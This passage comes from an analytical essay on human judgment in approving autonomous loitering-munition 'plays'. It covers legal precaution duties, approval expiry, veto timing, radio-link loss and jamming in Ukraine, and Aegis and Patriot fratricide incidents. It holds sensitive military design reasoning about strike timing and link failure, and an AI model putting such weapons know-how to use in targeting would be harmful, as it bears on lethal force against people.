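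Jensen argues, more radically, that Article 57 prescribes an analysis without requiring a human to perform it, and he thinks future weapons might do it as well as people or better. Such a weapon would make a new assessment at 07:12, so the age of the commander's judgment would matter much less. The argument depends on a capability that current systems lack, at least for weighing civilian harm against military advantage. Jensen also rejects the ICRC's view that the law requires judgments from those who "plan, decide upon and carry out attacks". The words of Article 57(2)(a) do not extend to carrying out attacks, and including it would require judgment closer to the moment of fire.

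### The case for deciding at the moment of fire

A person who decides at the moment of fire can respond to unexpected facts. Ramos (2026) argues in *We Shot the Wrong People* that this matters in close ground combat. He led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, and West Point's Modern War Institute published his article in October. He writes that a child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Soldiers use behavior and context to tell these apart, while software compares pixels with patterns it has learned. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean, where there is little they could misidentify.

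The invented valley falls between those extremes. A launcher is easier to recognize than a hostile intention, but what the people around it are doing may affect whether to strike. A driver who has stopped to change a tire may be gone in ten minutes, and a person watching could decide to wait.

Ramos's own experience shows that a decision made on the spot can still be wrong. In August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers and machine-gun team both reported movement, so he authorized them to fire. They engaged the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded, even though his information was current and his sources agreed. Deciding late removes errors caused by changes since the last look, but tired people can still misread the current situation. Ramos thinks an AI system that flagged contradictions might have helped, provided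 a person still made the decision.

In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany (2025) argues on normative grounds against autonomous weapons, even if they follow the rules of war better than humans do. If he is right, fresh imagery and a short window between approval and strike would make the example play safer without making it acceptable.

### Expiry, renewal and a last look

The simplest remedy is to let an approval expire. The time limit should run from the latest imagery, because an approval given at 06:00 can rest on much older images. If approvals lapsed 60 minutes after the latest imagery, the one in the example would end at 06:30, before launch, and the commander would need a new image. But another reconnaissance flight may warn the enemy, and the launchers may fire during the delay. A time limit also wouldn't reveal a car that arrives five minutes after the new image is taken.

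People can ignore expiry dates as well. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, relays a CNN report that the Pentagon's targeting platform had alerts prompting users to re-verify old information, and that commanders in a hurry ignored them. Analysts had reportedly updated mobile and higher-threat targets first, leaving fixed sites such as the school largely unverified. An expiry rule that blocks the launch would be stronger than an alert, but a commander under pressure might still click to renew the approval without any new information.

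A second remedy makes the approval depend on stated facts. The commander might write that no civilians are working in the orchard, that friendly troops are west of the river and that the launchers threaten a convoy due at 07:00. If one of these facts changes, the munitions must not strike until the commander approves again. This would halt the strike if the convoy had already passed safely, which the munitions' sensors would not detect. The remedy doesn't cover facts that nobody wrote down, and it requires a link to the munitions and someone to watch for changes. At Minab, an analyst had noticed the change, but the information never reached the people choosing targets.

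Software can help with monitoring, but it may also give false reassurance. Zee News reports that some American personnel expected Maven, the Palantir system they used to process targets, to identify old or conflicting intelligence. Maven did not do so before the strike, though there is no evidence that it malfunctioned. Palantir later built tools to recheck the underlying intelligence.

It is also hard to decide which changes should trigger a new approval. If five launchers each attracted civilian groups at the invented rate, a group would come near one of them every 24 minutes on average. The staff don't know where the launchers are, so they can't tell which arrivals matter. If every car in the valley stopped the play, it would be unusable, but a rule limited to large changes would miss a family beside a launcher. Requiring a new approval when something changes works better if a person has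 already seen the targets and can name the roads and buildings around them.

The third remedy is a final check by the munition's own sensors, which can provide some information that is only seconds old. Suppose the software has a 90 percent chance of detecting each civilian group near a launcher, independently of the others, never gives a false alarm, and holds fire after any detection. Without the check, 63 percent of strikes at 07:30 would come after at least one group had arrived. With it, the munitions would hold fire about 59 percent of the time, and civilians would still be nearby in about 10 percent of the strikes that went ahead.

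That is a large improvement, but it means giving up more than half the strikes. The independence assumption also makes the sensors look more reliable than they are, since whatever hides one group may hide the next. For example, a camera may miss every family that has gone indoors.

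## Whether the approval can be withdrawn in time

At 06:50, ten minutes into the example play, the commander may learn that the launchers have left or that a bus full of children has broken down in the valley. Whether anyone can then withdraw the approval depends on the controls, how many seconds remain before a strike, and whether the radio link is working.

### Four powers

Recalling the play stops all six munitions. Stopping one vehicle, perhaps because its camera has failed, removes only that munition. A veto forbids one strike on one object and leaves the rest of the play running. Changing the limits while the munitions are in the air means redrawing the boundary, shortening the window or lowering the number of strikes allowed.

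In the example play, the operator can only recall the whole team. The commander can order a recall but must reach the operator first. Nobody can veto a single strike, so an operator who doubts one match must end the whole play to prevent it, and may hesitate if the other matches look sound. Manufacturers advertise most loitering munitions as having some way to call off an attack, but giving each of the team's six munitions a separate abort button would not be enough. If the operator stops one munition from hitting a truck full of drainpipes, another may match the same truck a minute later. The software therefore has to attach the veto to the truck and send it to every munition. Any new limits must also reach all six. If jamming keeps a new boundary from reaching two of them, those two will still be flying under the old version of the approval.

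An operator can safely hold any power that only reduces the use of force, because the result stays within what the commander approved. Widening the boundary or adding a fifth strike requires a new approval from the commander. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) describes a way to prepare for such changes, using a scenario in which a commander sends an uncrewed ground vehicle to carry an injured soldier. The vehicle must report at once if its risk of detection rises above set limits, and must send a recommendation if a detour adds more than 5 percent to the journey. A commander could similarly require the munitions to report a civilian vehicle within 100 m of a match, though they could do so only over a working link.

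The Pentagon's directive has no rule for a disagreement between the commander who approved the play and the operator. If the commander orders a recall, the operator must obey. The harder case is when the operator wants to stop and the commander wants to continue. If the strike would be plainly unlawful, the operator must stop it anyway, because a superior's order does not excuse a manifestly unlawful attack. If there is only doubt, a sensible design would let either person stop the play but require both to restart it. Soviet rules worked somewhat like this aboard the submarine B-59 during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when the second-in-command, Vasili Arkhipov, blocked the use of nuclear torpedoes by refusing to agree to it. The drawback is that one overcautious person can waste a play that lasts only 50 minutes.

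### Waiting for consent or firing unless vetoed

A weapon with a human in the loop fires only if a person approves the strike, while one with a human on the loop fires unless a person vetoes the strike in time. Both consoles can show the same picture and a single button, but if the operator doesn't respond, only the second weapon fires.

*Cooperative interface of a swarm of UAVs* (2008) describes three ways to land an uncrewed vehicle: the operator flies it down, it lands itself while the operator can take over, or it lands itself and the operator cannot intervene. If the communication link breaks, the second becomes the third. Similarly, if the link to a weapon that fires unless vetoed breaks, the operator can no longer stop it, whereas a weapon that waits for consent will not fire.

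Suppose a distracted operator fails to answer one warning in ten, whatever the picture shows. If each strike requires the operator's consent, the force loses 10 percent of its good strikes, which sets back the mission. If strikes proceed unless the operator vetoes them, 10 percent of the mistaken strikes that the operator would have stopped go ahead, endangering whoever is near the target.

*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) asks whether a person who has very little time to override a weapon controls it at all. The paper adds that the enemy's weapons may not pause for a human override, which puts pressure on the operator, and it calls for guidelines on when a person can override an engagement. Guidelines would not help an operator who cannot veto the strike before the explosion, so the available time has to be settled first.

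### Counting the seconds

Suppose the designers add a veto to the example play, and each munition sends a picture and a warning before it strikes. Every duration below is an assumption.

| Step | Assumed duration | Time since the warning |
|---|---|---|
| The picture reaches the operator | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| The operator notices it | 4 seconds | 6 seconds |
| The operator judges it | 8 seconds | 14 seconds |
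| The veto reaches the munition | 2 seconds | 16 seconds |

If the munition sends its warning 12 seconds before impact, it strikes while the operator is still looking at the picture. Even a 16-second warning would leave the munition no time to pull out of its dive.

Twelve seconds is a plausible warning time for a small drone. Militarnyi's *American Hornet* reports that the cameras of the Hornet, an American strike drone that Ukraine uses against Russian supply trucks, can acquire a target from an average of 300 to 500 m. At an assumed 40 m per second, a drone would cover that distance in 7.5 to 12.5 seconds. But designers can lengthen the warning by having a loitering munition circle before it dives, an option Patriot crews facing an incoming missile do not have.

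With 30 seconds' warning, the operator can easily veto one strike. Several munitions may find targets at the same moment, however. If each warning takes 12 seconds of the operator's attention (4 to notice and 8 to judge), the veto for warning number n arrives after

4 + 12n seconds

The first veto arrives after 16 seconds, the second after 28 and the third after 40. One operator can therefore handle two simultaneous warnings in turn, but not three. Even if the operator noticed all three at once, the third veto would still take 32 seconds to arrive. If all four permitted strikes came together, the operator would need 52 seconds' warning to veto them all.

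Recalling the whole play is quicker, because one command can stop every munition 16 seconds after the first warning. An operator who runs out of time can do this, but it would also stop any good strikes. Alternatively, the designers could allow only one warning at a time. That would give the operator a fair chance to judge each picture, but launcher crews who hear the first explosion would have more time to drive away.

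The assumed 8 seconds for judgment also depends on what the munition sends the operator. *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (2020) recommends that designers work out when a drone needs to explain its behavior and what the explanation should contain. A close-up of the object, with a note that it could also be a pipe truck, would help the operator more than a symbol on a map.

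An operator can veto a strike only if the link to the munition is working. If we also assume that the link is up 80 percent of the time, a veto is available at most 80 percent of the time. The figure may be lower, because the link has to work both when the munition sends the picture and when the operator answers. If those two moments were independent, the link would work at both only 64 percent of the time, though long outages would bring the figure closer to 80. Over four strikes at unrelated moments, there is about a 59 percent chance that the link would be down for at least one, leaving nobody able to stop it.

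### Link loss in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine provides the best recent evidence on how radio links fail. As Ukrainska Pravda's *A shield against FPV drones* (2025) explains, an operator sends commands on certain radio frequencies, and the drone sends video back on a separate channel. A jammer broadcasts a stronger signal on the operator's frequencies. If this works, the drone crashes, or returns to base if it can.

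An operator needs both a control link and video to veto a strike. Schwennesen reports in *Eyewitness to war* that interference with control links has not disabled Ukraine's fleet of small drones, but that video remains an acute weakness for both sides. An operator who has lost only the video can still abort a strike but cannot see whether to do so.

Links also tend to fail just when a late veto would have to arrive. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator and now an analyst for a Ukrainian drone regiment, says that Russian jamming often cuts the signal shortly before impact. HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*, which relays his interview with Business Insider, adds that a steep dive can break the Hornet's connection to the Starlink satellites even without jamming. A link that works 80 percent of the time on average could therefore be far less reliable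 in the last few seconds. Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) reported in October that wider Starlink disruptions threatened Ukraine's progress in intercepting jet-powered drones.

One response is to replace the radio with a cable. A fiber-optic drone trails a thin line back to its operator, which leaves no signal to jam. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that such drones make up 70 percent of those Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. StrategyPage's *Ukrainian Attack Drones Outclass Russian Models* (2026) put the share at 32 percent for Ukraine as a whole and 24 percent for Russia in April, so the National Guard may be unusual. Neither article measures how often radio links fail, but units would have little reason to accept a cable if radio were dependable. A cable would preserve the operator's veto under jamming,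 but it would suit the example play badly because six munitions circling over the same 20 km² could tangle or snap their lines.

The other response is to build drones that don't need the link. Ukraine said that some of the drones that struck Russian aircraft in June 2025 used AI to find and hit their targets after losing the signal. Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* also cited a report by the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, which found that neither side was yet fielding AI drones at scale. A year later, Euromaidan Press (2026) reported that a growing share of Ukrainian strike drones could lock on to targets without a live connection to a pilot. In July, Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) described a Russian drone, the AI Molniya, that has no control antenna. Without one, the drone has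 no control link for Ukraine to jam, and its operators cannot call it back by radio.

### What the munitions do when the link fails

An approver needs to know what the munitions will do when the link fails, because the enemy can choose when that happens. Designers can usually make the munitions return, hold fire or continue as approved.

Some munitions fly back to a set point if they lose the link. This saves them for later use and keeps them from circling armed over villages, but it may show the enemy where the launch crew is. It also lets anyone with a good jammer end the attack. The return rule protects human judgment well, because no new strike follows the loss of the link and the commander must make a new decision before sending the munitions out again.

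Munitions that hold fire when the link fails stay in the area, keep searching and strike only once it returns. If the link is up 80 percent of the time and outages are unrelated to where the launchers are, the munitions miss about a fifth of their opportunities to strike. Continuous jamming from 07:05 would prevent strikes for the last 25 minutes, half the window. The operator can still veto any later strike, but the designers need a separate rule for a munition that is already diving when the link fails.

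The military case for letting munitions continue after they lose contact is that jamming would otherwise protect the launchers. The Council on Foreign Relations calls alternatives such as greater autonomy "vital" when jamming cuts the links between operators and their drones. Euromaidan Press remarks that a $1.5 million Russian jammer has no connection to break if the drone doesn't need one. But if the munitions continue, the enemy can use jamming to end human supervision without stopping the attack.

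Some drones have more than one of these options. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes a reconnaissance drone that, when it loses satellite navigation, can either return home or fly on through the jamming until navigation comes back. If the wrong option is chosen, the operators may lose the drone or some pictures, but an armed munition that flies on may kill someone.

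Continuing can also mean two different things in rival accounts of Ukrainian drones. Zhluktenko describes "target lock", in which the operator sees and marks a target, and the software follows it for the last few seconds if the link fails. In *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, a France 24 article reprinted by Modern Ghana, George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War says that the Hornet can select its own target and recognize a Russian truck or armored vehicle even without a connection to the pilot. Zhluktenko maintains that every system now in use keeps significant human involvement, especially in the choice of target. Perhaps units use the Hornet in different ways, but neither Zhluktenko nor Barros says so.

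Target lock is much easier to defend because a person has already judged the object, and losing the link removes only the chance to change that judgment. It can still fail, and Militarnyi mentions reports of misses when the Hornet's automatic lock didn't account for small obstacles. If the drone selects the target itself after the link fails, nobody has judged the object and nobody can veto the strike. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* expects operators to guide drones to an area where the drones then search for targets alone, but warns that a system error on a 200 km flight could endanger friendly forces or civilians.

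A compromise would let a munition finish a strike on an object that the operator has seen and chosen not to veto, but not start a new one. The Pentagon's 2012 directive had a similar rule for semi-autonomous weapons, but the 2023 version dropped it. In the example play, the compromise would prevent new strikes after 07:05, but the enemy could not save a launcher by switching on a jammer in the last seconds of a munition's dive.

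### The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I requires an attack to be cancelled or suspended once it becomes apparent that it is unlawful. The article doesn't limit this duty to particular people, so it covers an operator who never planned the attack as well as the commander who approved it. Customary law requires the parties to a conflict to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend such an attack.

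An operator who sees a family beside a launcher and realizes that a strike would be disproportionate must call it off if there is a working abort. Lawyers disagree about whether an attacker must also make sure that an abort exists and keeps working.

Armed forces have always used weapons that they could not call back. Horowitz and Scharre pointed out in 2015 that this was true of a thrown rock. CNAS gives the more modern example of the US Navy's Bat, a radar-guided glide bomb that homed in on ships by itself in 1945. No government believes that ordinary artillery is unlawful, as it would be if Article 57(2)(b) required every attacker to keep the means to cancel until impact. The article can therefore be read as imposing a duty to cancel that applies only while people can still stop the attack.

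The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that instructions given before an attack are not sufficient precautions on their own, because the duty to cancel is a continuing one. Attackers must keep collecting information until launch and, where feasible, during the attack. The ICRC bases its demand for timely human intervention partly on the duty to cancel and partly on the duty to choose means of attack that minimize civilian harm. If another available weapon would allow a person to intervene and so reduce that harm, the attacker may have to use it.

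Even the ICRC makes an exception for weapons that nobody can supervise if they have an effective mechanism to destroy or neutralize themselves, but it does not accept that the mechanism alone fulfills the duty of precaution. Some lawyers go further and would let the weapon cancel the attack based on its own sensor data. A munition that detected the family and broke off would then comply even after the link had failed, but it would not cancel the attack if its sensors failed to detect them.

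States have occasionally written a rule of this kind into a treaty. The ICRC cites the 1907 Hague Convention on naval mines, which required certain mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them, within one hour for unanchored contact mines. The convention shows that such a rule is possible. But it also supports the view that the general law does not require one for every weapon, because if it did, states would not have needed a special rule for mines.

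Article 57(2)(b) probably does not, by itself, prohibit weapons that nobody can stop after launch. But the comparison with artillery becomes less convincing the longer a weapon stays in the air. A shell usually lands within a minute or two, while the example munitions may search for 50 minutes, long enough for someone to learn that the attack has become unlawful. In a hypothetical case from CCDCOE's *Contesting and redirecting ongoing attacks*, a command center learns that the target of a missile in flight is a civilian home and steers the missile into an empty parking lot. A commander who could have kept the ability to redirect a weapon needs a good reason for giving it up.

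In the example play, the commander makes that choice at 06:00 by accepting what the munitions will do when the link fails. Letting them continue without the link might be justified over an empty desert, or if the launchers are about to fire on a town. Over a valley with houses, a commander who expects jamming and has munitions that can hold fire would be giving up a feasible precaution by letting them continue. When the link fails at 07:05, the operator does not breach the duty to cancel, because canceling is no longer possible. Any breach would lie in the commander's decision at 06:00.

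## Standing approval for automatic fire in Aegis and Patriot

Air defense crews have used force approved in advance for about forty years. A missile can reach a ship or a base before anyone can discuss it, so people decide beforehand what a computer may shoot at, and the computer applies their rule. The two best-documented American systems are Aegis, which the US Navy first fielded in 1983 and later installed on more than 80 warships, and Patriot, a ground-based system the Army first fielded in 1984.

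### How an Aegis captain approves fire in advance

Aegis connects a ship's radar to its weapons through a central computer. The crew control it with "doctrine statements", rules that let the computer take certain steps toward firing if a track (an object the radar has detected) has certain features. A Navy specification for combat system manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, describes doctrine as something people enter by hand to adjust and select the system's automated reactions.

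In his book *Army of None*, Paul Scharre describes these rules, which he watched a crew use in a simulator at the Navy's Aegis school in Virginia. The crew can operate the system manually or activate one of three kinds of doctrine.

| Aegis setting | What the computer does | What a person must do to fire |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Displays the track | Direct the whole engagement |
| Semi-Auto | Works out part of the firing solution | Decide to fire |
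| Auto SM | Does more of the preparation | Take a positive action |
| Auto-Special | Carries out the whole engagement | Nothing, though a person can stop it |

Different threats can have different settings. A captain might require a human action to fire on aircraft but let the computer fire by itself at cruise missiles, which give less warning. In the simulator, a manual shot took under a minute, Semi-Auto took less than half as long, and Auto-Special took only a few seconds.

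Months before a deployment, a board of the ship's officers and senior enlisted sailors drafts the doctrine statements, using intelligence about the region and the expected missions. The captain approves them. When the ship arrives, the crew tests them with the weapons disabled to see whether anything in the local environment would wrongly trigger them. Only the captain may activate a statement, unless written orders delegate that power to the tactical action officer on watch. Captain Pete Galluch, who ran the school, told Scharre that he was comfortable sailing for months with no doctrine active, as long as he had it tested and ready to switch on in seconds.

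Aegis therefore separates approving a rule from activating it. The captain can approve a statement in port and leave it inactive until the ship expects a fight. The approver of the example play makes no such second judgment.

The crew can also physically stop the ship from firing. No weapon can launch unless someone inserts a key in the Fire Inhibit Switch and turns it to green. At red, the switch cuts the voltage to the weapons, whatever the software does. Even with Auto-Special active, the officer in Scharre's demonstration turned the key to green only for the shot, then immediately back to red. The crew could also destroy the missile in flight. But this was a staged demonstration. Under a mass attack the key would presumably stay at green, because automatic fire is meant for moments when a watch of ten or twelve people can't keep up.

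### Patriot's two modes

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorizes the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires at anything that meets its criteria unless an operator stops it. Operators can abort a missile in flight in either mode, and they can set the mode separately for different threats.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, traces Patriot's automatic mode to an earlier system called Safeguard. Safeguard's designers expected it to fight the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where a high degree of automation made sense. Patriot works lower down, in airspace it may share with friendly jets. Engineers reused Safeguard's firing logic even though the conditions that had justified it no longer applied.

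The Army at first told Patriot crews not to use the automatic mode. It changed that guidance in the 1991 Gulf War because people could not manage every step of engaging a ballistic missile in the time available. Hawley says the Army came out of the war overconfident, then cut crews' training and experience. He described the dangers in a 1992 paper. A member of the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that went wrong in 2003.

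Scharre also notes that ships' officers write Aegis doctrine for their own deployment, whereas designers had written Patriot's rules years earlier and its operators could only choose among a few modes. A commander who takes a target profile on trust from a library of plays is closer to the Patriot operator than to the Aegis captain.

### The British Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq was descending toward a base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Its computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and displayed it as coming straight at the battery. The crew queried it through the identification friend or foe (IFF) system, to which friendly aircraft should reply automatically, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide. They fired in self-defense,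 killing the pilot and navigator.

The British inquiry found that the crew had followed their rules of engagement. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The crew's training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had spent little time on false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

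The crew launched this missile themselves, so it was not automatic fire. But they relied on a target profile that other people had written for a much wider range of circumstances. A commander who approves the example play relies on its launcher profile in the same way.

Several other safeguards had failed. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably in the power supply, that its crew didn't know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only through a neighboring battery. Planners had written the return procedures without considering where the Patriots were. An approver who checked only the area, the hours and the type of target would have missed all these problems.

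### The American F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second look at each target, so they ordered Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby. Someone would then have to bring the launchers back to ready before the system could fire.

On 2 April a Patriot radar reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. The likely cause was interference from another Patriot radar. The Army had placed its batteries along the highway to Baghdad, and their beams may have overlapped. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the director only wanted to prepare. But the battalion's batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the order amounted to an order to fire.

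Two missiles launched at once. They switched on their own seekers near where the radar had placed the target, then found and homed in on a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. His IFF was working and the Patriot radar had correctly displayed his jet as an aircraft, but this did not protect him because the classification error concerned a different track.

The director had no time to judge the target after giving the order, because the launch followed as soon as a launcher was ready. Someone could still have aborted the missiles in flight, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the director for failing to do so. Hawley considered this unfair hindsight. Scharre, however, writes that nobody was found at fault in either shootdown, so perhaps the Army did not act on the recommendation.

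Standby added a human decision, but the person making it either did not know or had forgotten what would follow. The same could happen with a play if an operator believes "start" sends the munitions to circle and wait, when it actually lets them strike.

### A rare error and a high share of wrong shots

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, called Patriot's missile defense in Iraq a "substantial success". Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The board was confident of eight successes and judged the ninth probable. None of the Iraqi missiles caused damage or deaths, though the board conceded that they were relatively slow and did not break up in flight.

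The two shootdowns killed three airmen. The two aircraft and the nine real missiles make 11 targets, so 18 percent of the targets were wrong. Scharre's figure is 25 percent, but his count includes an American F-16 that fired on a Patriot battery, which was a different kind of error.

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriots shot down only about one aircraft for every 20,500. Mistakes still made up nearly a fifth of the targets because there were more than 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile. The example play has a much less lopsided mix, with 5 launchers among 60 other trucks, but its invented error rate of 2 percent per truck is about 400 times Patriot's rate per sortie. The comparison is rough because many sorties never came near a Patriot and others passed several.

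The board described Patriot's operating protocol as "largely automatic", which would suit a heavy missile attack but not airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. It wanted operators to have more control, with new software, displays and training to support them. It also blamed poor IFF performance and weak communication between air defense units.

Hawley doubts that more operator control would help much without better operators. People are bad at watching a screen for hours and then intervening correctly within seconds, and the Patriot crews showed automation bias, which psychologists have also studied in experiments. He says officials had long claimed to meet a requirement for "positive human control" when there was little more than "a warm body" at the console. In his view, an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is effectively fully automated. The Army later taught trainees to question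 the system's classifications, but didn't lengthen their training much. As of 2017, similar incidents still occurred in software tests, especially when events departed from the script.

Requiring permission for every shot also carried a risk. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorization, even in self-defense. Ballistic missiles often arrive before a unit can get that authorization, and Hawley says the rule effectively removed Patriot from combat. No more missiles came, so nobody learned what harm the restriction would have done.

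### Iran Air 655

The worst accident involving an Aegis ship did not involve automatic fire. On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when two aircraft took off in close succession from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military flights shared. They were an Iranian F-14 fighter and Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner whose normal route led toward the ship.

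The crew confused the two tracks. The fighter turned away, while the airliner kept to its route and transmitted its IFF signal. The ship sent several warnings on military and civilian frequencies and got no answer. The captain believed that a fighter was about to attack and ordered the ship to fire, killing all 290 people on the airliner.

Critics of advance approval want a person to judge each target using current information. The captain of the Vincennes did that before he ordered fire on Iran Air 655, and the information that should have stopped him was available on the ship. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defense operators, also examines the shootdowns of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and a Ukrainian airliner in 2020.

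Robert Work, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense, blames cognitive overload in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) and suggests that better automation might have prevented the shootdown. He notes that the commanders were dealing with gunboats and a perceived air threat near a commercial airway. Scharre goes further and argues that a well-written doctrine statement should not have triggered fire on an airliner that was transmitting IFF on a commercial route. That is plausible, but it assumes that the rule's author would have thought of airliners. The people who wrote Patriot's criteria had not allowed for a friendly jet descending to land with a broken transponder.

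Human error and machine error are also harder to separate than they seem. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that flaws in buying and developing software contribute to military accidents, and the Vincennes is one of its cases. If that is right, decisions made years earlier contributed to the captain's mistake. The operator of the example play would similarly depend on designers, who decide what appears on the screen and how long it stays there.

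### A new Aegis accident

Scharre wrote that no Aegis ship had had a similar incident in the nearly thirty years since the Vincennes incident. He credited the crews' constant practice at sea and their habit of distrusting the automation. Hawley told him that Navy leaders were "absolutely paranoid" about a repeat.

That record ended just before midnight GMT on 21 December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from the carrier it was escorting in the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. The crew of the downed jet ejected and survived. The cruiser's crew had mistaken both jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. The carrier group had entered the Red Sea seven days earlier and launched its first strikes on Houthi targets in Yemen only hours before the shootdown, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The Houthis had responded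 with drones and missiles sooner than the Gettysburg's crew expected.

A Navy investigation published in December 2025 found that the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and that action at multiple levels could have prevented it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the investigation also found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

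The finding concerns a captain's decision, so the accident resembles the Vincennes shootdown more than the F/A-18 loss of 2003, and it is not evidence against doctrine statements as such. It does weaken the argument that the Navy's procedures had made Aegis safe, because those procedures rely on trained people and working equipment. A captain who lacks either may misjudge a target in either manual or automatic mode.

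### Why hunting launchers is different

An air defense rule usually responds to what the target is doing. The speed and course of a missile diving toward a ship show that it is a threat, and a crew that waits may die. A launcher under a net in an orchard may be doing nothing. If the munitions don't attack it, the commander usually loses only a chance to destroy it, although the loss is greater if the launcher is about to fire on a town. This difference helps explain why Directive 3000.09 exempts some local defense from senior review.

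Targets are also easier to tell apart in the sky and on the open sea than on land. A ballistic missile flies in an arc, which distinguishes it from an aircraft in level flight. Commanders can set safe corridors for returning aircraft, as the Defense Science Board recommended, and require them to carry transponders. They can't do the same for civilian traffic on a road, such as a truck full of drainpipes or a family driving to market. Even with these advantages, crews in the Gulf, Kuwait, Iraq and the Red Sea hit the wrong aircraft.

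Air defense crews are stationed with their weapons. A Patriot battery protects a known position, and an Aegis captain stands a few meters from the key that disables the ship's weapons, so an enemy can't cut the captain off from that key by jamming a radio link. Being there also puts crews in danger, and people who believe they are about to be hit tend to fire early. The operator of the example play is in no danger from an unidentified truck and can more easily wait for another look.

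Aegis crews test their rules in the place where the rules will apply, and this practice would transfer well to plays for autonomous weapons. The day before the example play, an unarmed drone could fly over the valley and run the target profile on the ordinary traffic there. If it classified six trucks as launchers, the commander would have a reason to tighten the profile or reject the play.

The United States developed a weapon for almost the same job as the example play. After the 1991 war, as Work recounts, the Pentagon built the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), a loitering munition, to find ballistic missile launchers that hid between shots. It could fly 70 miles, search 62 square miles (about 160 km², or eight times the area of the example play) and destroy anything that matched its target library. It passed its tests, but the department's leaders never fielded it because they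 thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially over a larger area or a longer search. A data link would have let a person check the target, but also raised the cost and given the enemy something new to attack. Aegis and Patriot could already fire automatically, so those leaders evidently did not think that accepting automatic fire in air defense meant accepting it for hunting launchers on land.

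## The criticism that play approval becomes a rubber stamp

The commander's name on the example play shows who approved it at 06:00, but not whether that person judged it or simply signed it. Critics of AI in targeting fear that human approval becomes a rubber stamp, with people no longer weighing what they approve. If this happens with plays, an armed force could name a responsible commander for every attack even though nobody had really decided that it should go ahead.

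### The argument in steps

The approver normally sees a summary that someone else wrote. For the example play, a staff officer or a planning program would condense the imagery, the munitions' test results and the traffic reports into a map and a few lines of text. The summary may describe the target profile as "mobile rocket launchers" and leave out that the munitions mistake 2 percent of other trucks for launchers.

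The commander has little chance to check the play. Checking its target profile would mean studying test images or questioning the engineers, who may be asleep on another continent. The launch is 40 minutes away, and other plays may need review in that time. If similar plays have gone well before, the commander will have to explain a refusal but not an approval. So the commander signs, as on almost every other morning. Critics say the signature puts the commander's name to choices that the play's writers, its reviewers and the software had already made.

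A low refusal rate does not prove that approval has become a rubber stamp, since commanders should approve good plays. Critics also have to show that commanders would approve bad ones. Suppose a planner had mistakenly drawn the boundary around a busy truck park. The commander's approval involves real judgment, even on mornings when nothing needs changing, if the commander would have noticed that mistake and moved the boundary, but not if the commander would have signed anyway.

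The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, do little to improve the summary. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive does not cover software that analyzes intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action for a commander. They call it a flawed presumption that such tools preserve human judgment.

### Who makes it

Critics usually have target-by-target approval in mind, as did the US government when it warned in 2018 about operators who approve strikes by reflex. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes how AI moves sensing, targeting and parts of judgment "deeper into the system". Dorsey and Bo's *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (2025) examines the wider process by which armed forces choose and attack targets, and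 warns that cognitive bias, system error and speed can distort oversight.

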